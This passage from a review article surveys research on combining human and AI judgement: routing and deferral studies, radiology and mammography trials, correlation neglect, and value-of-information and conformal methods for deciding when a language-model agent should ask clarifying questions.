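The most important factor was whether the person or the model was more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which a model was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model's advice, still below the model's 73%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice.

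Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust advice about it. Arithmetic may partly explain this. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the model helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. People who are right 55% of the time on their own will struggle to achieve this in the cases where a more accurate model disagrees with them.

These averages are weak evidence about deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

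Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. When people saw explanations, the average effect was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them. But the positive average is based on 24 effects, its interval includes zero, and no study varied feedback experimentally.

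### How much routing gains with newer models

All of those experiments predate mid-2023. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions without help, three to five per question. Xu and colleagues then built routers that chose between the model's answer and the human majority's, based on how confident each was.

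The routing test excluded one set of factual questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. On the remaining 952 test questions, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time, the model 68.9% and the best router 69.3%. The router's gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

Routing questions between the humans and the model could not have improved accuracy much. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect router would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The routers also had no good way to find those questions. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The routers used the model's answer for 93% to 99% of the questions.

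For a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which models still make many mistakes. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on matters such as whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a model is lying. The 416 human raters were much closer to the model in accuracy this time. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet.

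Shi and colleagues measure the room for improvement with two shares. Let $\Omega$ be the share of questions on which the humans are right and the model is wrong, and let $R$ be the share on which the reverse is true. A perfect router gets everything right that either of them gets right, so its gain over the better of the two is

$$\min(\Omega, R).$$

Here $\Omega$ was 12.7% and $R$ was 15.5%. A perfect router would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time, 12.7 points better than the model alone.

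On average, actual routers achieved none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, correction method and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the pairs averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone. A random right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When agreement among raters was the confidence measure for human answers, the figure was 64%. Adjusting the confidence levels to match observed accuracy did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

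These studies used lay raters, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts might do much better on specialist questions. Medicine provides some evidence about experts.

### Evidence from medicine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. They saw each X-ray by itself, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

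The model, from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the model's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the model was uncertain. Clinical history, which the model lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The radiologists thus had useful information of their own but did not combine it well with the model's predictions.

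Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the model's prediction. If missing a disease is harmful enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction, and the model should decide the rest. Compared with radiologists reading everything unaided, the most accurate division would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a radiologist's reading costs. They calculated this from experimental data, though, and radiologists who knew they were getting only certain cases might read them differently.

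Studies that apply deferral rules to old records also support dividing cases between humans and models. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compares four ways of detecting acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on X-rays. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate, and the model alone was 84.7% accurate. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model went first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, but only 82.4% when the physician went first and deferred to the model. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the model-first approach is more accurate than the model alone.

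CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind (2023), learns when to accept a diagnostic model's output and when to defer to clinicians. It needs only the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for past cases. On UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial models tested.

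*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a similar system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing advanced scarring and the model at diagnosing early scarring, and deferral cut the number of radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. Google DeepMind calls CoDoC's settings hypothetical. CoDoC's tests used clinicians' opinions from existing records, so they could not show whether clinicians would be as accurate if the system sent them mostly doubtful scans.

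MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's breast-screening programme, applied a related idea. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, a model first scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

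*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model (roughly 82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This meets the trial's requirement that the new method be no more than 20% worse, but it does not establish a reduction.

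Screening did find a larger share of cancers with the model (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and in both groups 98.5% of healthy women got a correct all-clear. Earlier analyses found that screening with the model detected 29% more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

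MASAI is good evidence for letting a model decide how much human attention a case gets. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test full deferral. The model also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the results combine the effects of routing and advice. A test of complementarity would also need a group that relied on the model alone, which the trial did not have.

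### Why advice fails to help

People often accept wrong advice. Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

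Shi and colleagues observed harm from model assistance on the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Raters without help were right on 36.7% of these questions, while raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because raters who saw the answers did better where Sonnet was right. On one set of lie-detection questions, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not simply deferring to it. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

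Advice that makes human errors resemble the model's also reduces the benefit of using a router. If the person repeats the model's mistake, the router's choice makes no difference because both answers are wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists made a different pair of mistakes. They gave the model's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This second mistake is called correlation neglect. To measure both, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs, which in slightly simplified form is

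$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b \log \Lambda.$$

Here $p_0$ is the radiologist's probability of disease before seeing the prediction, and $p$ is the probability after. $\Lambda$ measures how much more likely the prediction is with the disease than without it, and $b$ is the weight the radiologist gives it. In a correct update, $b$ is 1 and $\Lambda$ is calculated given what the radiologist already knows.

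Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are even before anyone looks at the evidence. The X-ray multiplies those odds by three, and the patient's history divides them by four. A doctor who has seen both puts the odds at 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A model that saw only the X-ray and read it the same way reports odds of 3 to 1. This gives the doctor no new information, so $\Lambda$ should be 1 and her estimate should stay the same. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by three and her estimate rises to 69%. Even if she gives it only half weight, with $b = 0.5$, her estimate rises to 57%. Both estimates are above 50%, so she now favours a diagnosis that the evidence does not support.

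Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the correct update goes in the opposite direction from one that ignores the evidence the radiologist and the model share. For instance, a moderately worrying prediction can be reassuring if the image looked so bad that the radiologist should have expected a higher prediction. Seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate in these assessments, although updating correctly would have made them more accurate.

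### When withholding advice is best

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when correlation neglect makes an AI's advice harmful. They divide the effect of advice into the value of the AI's information beyond what the human already knows and a penalty for using the AI's information badly. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the value. The value and the penalty both depend on overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that the human already has.

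A simple case illustrates the result. Suppose a human estimates a quantity by averaging 30 equally reliable readings, and three quarters of the AI's readings are also among the human's. The human averages all the readings as if none were shared, so the shared ones count twice. If the human has $h$ readings, the AI has $a$ and they share $k$, the combined estimate is as accurate as one from

$$\frac{(h+a)^2}{h+a+2k}$$

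separate readings. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| AI's readings | Human alone | AI alone | Human with advice | If nothing counted twice | Best actual option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 12 | 29.4 | 33 | Human alone |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 31.3 | 35 | Human with advice |
| 32 | 30 | 32 | 34.9 | 38 | Human with advice |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 37.7 | 40 | AI alone |

With this much overlap, withholding the advice is best until the AI has half as many readings as the human. Advice then helps until the AI has about 36 readings. Beyond that, the AI alone is more accurate than the human with advice, because the human double-counts. If the overlap is one half or less, the human is always more accurate with advice than without it.

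Amin and colleagues find the same patterns in their more general model. With low overlap, the best arrangement changes from a human with AI advice to the AI alone as the AI improves. With intermediate overlap, it is best to withhold advice at first. With high overlap, advice is never best, and the decision should pass directly from the human to the AI.

Buying a better model might therefore make a hospital's doctors better or worse, depending on how much evidence they already share with the model. The conclusions also assume that people never learn to correct for shared evidence, though the feedback studied by Berger and colleagues might teach them to.

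### A theorem about merging two forecasts

A formula can merge the human's and the model's predictions, for example by following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved a "no free lunch" theorem that limits this approach. As Nalisnick and colleagues summarise it, when two or more predictors give calibrated probabilities, any deterministic rule for merging them can do worse than the worst predictor, unless the rule is trivial, such as always following the same predictor.

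The following 300 yes-or-no cases show how a reasonable rule can fail:

| Cases | Human's confidence | Human right | Model's confidence | Model right | More confident one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 where they disagree | 60% | 60 | 70% | 40 | 40 |
| 100 where they disagree | 70% | 40 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 100 where they agree | 70% | 100 | 70% | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 200 | | 200 | 180 |

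Suppose a human and a model are both calibrated. Each states 70% confidence on 200 cases and is right on 140 of them, and states 60% on another 100 and is right on 60. Following whichever is more confident on each case can give only 180 right answers, fewer than the 200 that each gets alone. Following the less confident one would then give 220, but that rule does worse than either alone when their errors are independent.

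The theorem therefore rules out a universal formula that needs only two calibrated probabilities, but it does not rule out complementarity. Amin and colleagues point out that the result applies when nobody knows how the two sets of predictions are related. From records of both parties' answers to the same cases, like those used to train routers, one could learn that in this example the less confident side is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

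Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a trained router must be calibrated finely enough to distinguish cases where the human is better from cases where the model is. This may be impossible if the human's advantage comes from information the system cannot observe. For example, if two patients have identical scans but one sounds breathless to the doctor, the router has to treat both alike. It can still learn that doctors do better on average on scans of that kind, so hidden information limits the gain but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

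### What people can still add as models improve

As a model gets better, the possible gain from adding a person shrinks, because it can't exceed the model's error rate. On the factual questions that Xu and colleagues left out, even a perfect partner could have added only 1.7 points. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks to find their eight, often rejecting benchmarks because models scored almost perfectly on them, so their 12.7% rate of useful human corrections is not typical of everything models do. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually perform best at every level of overlap.

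People make different mistakes from models. Shi and colleagues found that human errors were less correlated with a model's errors than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other. A perfect router between a human group and either model would have been right on 78% to 79% of held-out questions, compared with 75% for a perfect router between the two models. However, the routers tested could not exploit this difference.

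Combining separate answers from people and models may be an easier way to benefit from both. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Adding an AI model to a group of humans, or a human to a group of models, improved the diagnoses because their different errors partly cancelled out. But people have to work on every case, so this doesn't save them time the way deferral does.

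People also have information that models lack, such as the clinical history in the radiology experiment. Some of this advantage is temporary. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the model's lack of clinical histories to logistics and privacy rules, and a hospital that solved those problems could give a model the same records.

More capable models may be better at recognising when a person has an advantage. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model and a human one player each in a maze. Either player could reach the target, and the model chose who moved. The three models that could solve the maze reliably almost always moved their own player when the human's route was no shorter. When it was shorter, they gave the human the first move in about 80% of games. The fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, showed no such pattern. However, the models could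 see the whole maze, which made each side's advantage clearer than it is in most real tasks, and the only human players were four of the paper's authors.

Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether a system's behaviour matches what people intend will continue to require people. Better general knowledge only partly helps a system make this judgement. The payroll tool from the earlier example may calculate bonuses better than its user, but the user knows which Sarah should get one.

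## How a language model can decide whether a question is worth asking

A system that defers hands the task to someone else, but one that asks for clarification still has to finish the task itself. The answer therefore helps only if it changes the system's estimate of the user's goal enough to change what it does. The system also has to identify the missing information and ask for it specifically. If a payroll tool can't determine which Sarah should get a bonus, it should ask "Which Sarah?", because "Can you tell me more?" may not get the information it needs.

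### The value of a question

Decision theorists have had a rule for this since the 1960s. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from having an answer before acting, and a question is worth asking if its value is higher than its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language-model agents. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the agent gives to reading $\theta$ of a request, and let $U(\theta, a)$ measure how good action $a$ is if that reading is correct. The expected result of acting now is

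$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a).$$

If the agent asks question $q$ and gets answer $y$, its probabilities change to $b_y$. The value of the question is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Suppose a customer with two active orders asks an agent to cancel "my order". The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the newer order and 0.3 to the older one. Cancelling the wrong order carries a penalty of 10, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1 for the customer's time. Acting now has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the customer's answer is always right, asking has a penalty of 1. If the answer is right 90% of the time, the agent should still follow it, and the expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

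| Probabilities of the two readings | Act now | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, even a perfect answer could save only 0.5, so asking is not worthwhile. The imperfect answer has no value, because even if the customer names the older order, its probability rises from 5% to only 32%, and the agent would still cancel the newer one.

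If the user's answers are always correct, the decision to ask follows Chow's rule, with asking in place of abstaining. Suppose a question has a loss of 1 and a mistake has a loss of 10. The agent should then ask when its confidence is below 90%. This threshold rises with the stakes. If cancelling the wrong order had a loss of 100, acting at 95% confidence would have an expected loss of 5, so the agent should ask, but an agent with a fixed 90% threshold would act.

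Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probabilities, predict the user's possible answers and update the probabilities after each one. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives for each condition and did not tune their own method. However, the agent chose from a prepared set of questions, so the experiments did not test whether it could write a good one.

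The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, its reward with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, its reward was −0.96, while an agent that never asked got 0. If the model's probabilities were correct, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn from asking.

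### Checking whether the answer changes the program

A question has no value if every answer leads to the same action. A coding agent can test this by running a program written for each answer and comparing the results. Suppose a user wants a function that removes duplicates from a list. The agent could ask whether to keep the first copy of each item or the last. For the list 3, 1, 3, keeping the first copy gives 3, 1 and keeping the last gives 1, 3. Asking whether the function should use a loop would have no value by this test, because the result is the same either way.

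Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, turn this check into a method with four steps:

1. A language model lists possible questions about the requirement, round after round, until two rounds in a row add nothing new. It writes two plausible answers to each question.
2. It drops questions that do not concern the program's required behaviour, as well as those the requirement already answers. In the latter case, it must cite the text that settles the question.
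3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven. An output counts only if two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. The question stays if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
4. The agent asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to a limit of five, and skips any that earlier answers have settled.

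An older method, ClarifyGPT, samples several programs from the requirement alone and asks a question if they behave differently. But bugs can also cause such differences. CONTRA filters out isolated bugs by taking a vote among three programs. Each group of programs is written for a particular answer, so a difference between groups points to a particular question.

Fang and colleagues tested the methods on 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones. The benchmark lists the questions that each incomplete task requires. In the table, precision is the share of an agent's questions that match something new on the list, recall is the share of listed questions that the agent asks, and F1 combines the two. The figures are averages over four models.

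| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Second agent reviews the decision (Ask-or-Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA was clearly the best method, though it missed 62% of the listed questions. The resulting programs improved much less. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of CONTRA's programs passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 64.0% for ClarifyGPT and 62.5% for the simple prompt.

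One reason may be that a change in behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a question to have value. CONTRA does not estimate how likely each answer is or how bad a mistake would be. It would treat the two rows of the cancellation example alike, because in both the answer determines which order the agent cancels.

### Information gain about the user's goal

Another approach is to measure how much a question reduces uncertainty about the goal. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 0 when one reading is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.88 bits. The expected information gain of a question about goal $G$, with answer $A$, is

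$$I(G; A) = \mathbb{E}_A\big[H(G) - H(G \mid A)\big].$$

In the cancellation example, a perfect answer removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty, while an answer that is right 90% of the time removes 0.46 bits on average.

Calculating this for open-ended requests would require averaging over every possible goal and reply. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid this by using a simpler quantity as a training reward. During training, the true goal $G^*$ is known, and the reward for question $Q$ and answer $A$ in context $x$ is

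$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the length of the goal description in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If the average log probability per token rises from −2.0 to −1.5, the reward is 0.5. Not asking has a reward of zero. The simulated user reveals information only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague ones.

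Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent in simulated customer service, then tested it on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over the two areas, the agent's success rate was 17.8% with the trained model, 15.4% without questions, and 14.9% with the small model before training. Training also reduced how often the small model stepped in, from 4.2 times per task to 1.3. Training it on another model's ratings of question quality lowered success to 13.2%, so a question that looks good is not necessarily useful. These differences are small, amounting to about two extra successes in each area. Across five different agents, the average gain over not asking was 3.7%.

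Information gain also doesn't measure whether the answer will affect what the agent does. Suppose a travel agent thinks a trip is equally likely to be for work or pleasure, and that there is a 70% chance the user wants a morning flight. Asking about the purpose removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and asking about the time removes 0.88 bits. But if only the time affects which flight to book, the question about the purpose has no value.

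### Explicit beliefs about what the user wants

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two measures directly. In its method, REVOIR, a language model writes several hypotheses about the user's intent in ordinary language and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The model drafts candidate questions, simulates the user's replies under different hypotheses, and updates the weights after each reply. It then estimates how much the replies would improve its best action, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's effort.

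On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR gave answers of similar quality to those from a version that used information gain and a version that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. But with GPT-5.4-mini, those two versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

The method also accounts for users' ability to correct mistakes afterwards. If the customer could undo a wrong cancellation for a total loss of 2, acting now would have an expected loss of only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent should act without asking. In a test with a small Llama model and simulated users who could correct its answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any of the other methods.

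In a second test, agents planned household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. With the example profiles, REVOIR did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Without them, it matched that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions.

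Like the method of Dong and colleagues, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early. Suppose there are four equally likely readings, with a penalty of 10 for a wrong guess and 3 for each yes-or-no question. Guessing now has an expected penalty of 7.5. Asking one question leaves two readings, for an expected total of 3 + 5 = 8, so the agent guesses immediately, even though two questions would identify the correct reading for a total penalty of 6.

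Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, use a belief model to measure how well agents work out a task. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the full state. Here the user's real task is hidden, and the agent sees only the conversation. After each turn, they have the model rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that the list does not reveal the answer.

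When 14 models started from vague requests, the task they ranked first at the point of committing was correct in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Guessing would give 7%, and people in the same setting reached 48%. The GPT-5.4 models usually committed within one to three turns, and their uncertainty hardly fell. In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model ranked the correct task higher than the smallest did, but it was also confidently wrong more often. A value-of-information rule does not help when a model is confident in the wrong task, because the calculation will show no benefit from asking.

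### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

With conformal prediction, a developer chooses an acceptable error rate and uses past cases to determine when the agent must ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots in a system called KnowNo. If someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, the robot should ask which one to use.

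To calibrate the system, Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios with known correct actions. For each one, a language model wrote four possible next steps, and the system added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gave each option a probability. The score for a scenario was 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option.

For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts the 400 scores and takes the 341st lowest, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. Suppose this score is 0.8. In new situations, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If the plastic bowl has 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both and asks. If they have 80% and 10%, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

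If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In general, for a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the set $C(x)$ of remaining options contains the correct option $y$ with probability

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

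This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. It requires exchangeability, which *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) defines as the joint distribution of the cases staying the same however they are reordered. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but a robot's cases may not be if it moves to a kitchen with different objects and users.

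*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also marginal, meaning it is an average over calibration sets and new cases. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold to obtain a guarantee that holds for a given calibration set with 99% confidence, but it is still an average over situations. If 80% of instructions are clear and the set always contains the right action for them, the set can contain the right action for only a quarter of the ambiguous instructions and the overall rate will still be 85%.

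To complete 85% of its tasks, the robot must also perceive its surroundings correctly and carry out the chosen action. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes users always answer correctly. If the robot asks in two thirds of cases and users are wrong a tenth of the time, the guaranteed rate falls from 85% to about 78%.

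When a task has several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of steps. When the robot instead used a method based on the model's raw probabilities, it asked for help at 72% of steps for the same rate of correct plans.

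The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the system asks more questions. In another test, replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, raised the rate of asking from 67% to 86%. Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the model with a penalty whenever more than one option remains. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model infer what the user wants before judging which behaviour fits. This makes the model less overconfident and lowers the rate of asking.

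Other recent papers show that the guarantee can be unattainable or can fail after calibration. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) points out that when a system samples its candidate answers, and the samples include no right answer in 12% of cases, no threshold can achieve more than 88% coverage. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing a model's numerical precision or the randomness of its output after calibration can break the guarantee, even if the tasks stay the same. A developer who compresses a model to save money therefore needs to calibrate it again.

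### When the model's probabilities hide the gap

All these methods depend on the model's output to show that something is missing. Suppose the correct probabilities in the cancellation example are 0.7 and 0.3, but the model estimates 0.95 and 0.05. It calculates that acting has an expected loss of 0.5, so it doesn't ask, but the correct expected loss is 3.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard uncertainty measures detect such gaps. They wrote 539 factual questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacked a detail needed to answer it. Across five models, they applied 16 measures, including the probability of the answer, agreement among repeated answers and the model's stated confidence.

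Most measures overstated uncertainty when a question had several acceptable answers, which could lead an agent to ask needlessly. They understated it when a detail was missing, because models tended to choose one interpretation and answer confidently. Uncertainty was then lower than for ordinary wrong answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers and 0 is a random one, the best measure scored 0.64 on the single-answer questions. The best score was 0.45 after Goloburda and colleagues added the questions with missing details.

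The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the incomplete questions, but the prompt told them to give only a short answer, so this is weak evidence of how often they would ask without that instruction. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering. For two of the five models, stated confidence was the best measure on the mixture with incomplete questions, which suggests that some models can recognise that information is missing even when their answers don't reveal it.

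Sampling more answers may not help if they all rest on the same interpretation. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that paraphrasing a question or generating answers to it can remove the ambiguity before anyone measures it. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) instead compare answers from several models. They acknowledge that these answers can still agree when a request lacks essential information, so they have another model judge whether the request itself is complete.

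The results of Fang and colleagues also suggest that looking for gaps directly works better than checking whether answers differ. ClarifyGPT, which relies on such differences, found 37% of the listed questions with GPT-5-mini but only 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, possibly because Gemini's programs were more often based on the same assumption. CONTRA writes programs for both answers to a question even if the model would always have chosen one of them, but it can do so only for questions the model generates.

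A separate check on the finished work can find more of these decisions. Fang and colleagues built a tool that reviews a coding agent's changes without reading the agent's own report. Of the 262 decisions the tool listed across 40 tasks, 116 came only from this review. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly found that adding a separate ambiguity signal to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model tested. However, the models that learn to produce this signal need training examples that people or other systems have labelled as ambiguous.

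## Training language models to ask clarifying questions

Chat models learn much of their behaviour from comparisons. A rater reads a conversation and marks the best of two or more candidate replies, and training then makes similar replies more likely. The rater doesn't see how the conversation would have continued, so they may prefer a reply that looks complete but guesses what the user meant over a question that would have led to an excellent answer.

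Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models so often choose one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. Earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues, cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), gives this some support. It found that models trained on human preferences attempted fewer follow-up questions.

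### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's solution is to rate a clarifying question only after the conversation has continued. They start from factual questions to which annotators gave several correct answers, and treat each answer as the one that a different simulated user wants. Each user replies to the clarifying question, and the model then answers each of them. If user $i$ wants answer $y_i$ and gets $\hat{y}_i$, the question's score is

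$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

A direct answer is scored the same way, but every user gets the same answer. If four users want four different answers, a direct answer can score at most 25%, while a question that lets the model satisfy three of them scores 75%. If the scores are tied, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages questions that don't help anyone.

The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. F1 here combines the share of wanted answers that the model gave with the share of the model's answers that someone wanted.

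| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Same, plus ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Same, plus scores from the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ratings in the third row came from an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They helped Llama 2 and made little difference to the other two models, while scores from the later answers added 5 to 7 points for all three. This is good evidence that ratings of single replies are a poor guide to which question is useful. It is weaker evidence that such ratings make models answer instead of asking, because the ratings here compared one question with another.

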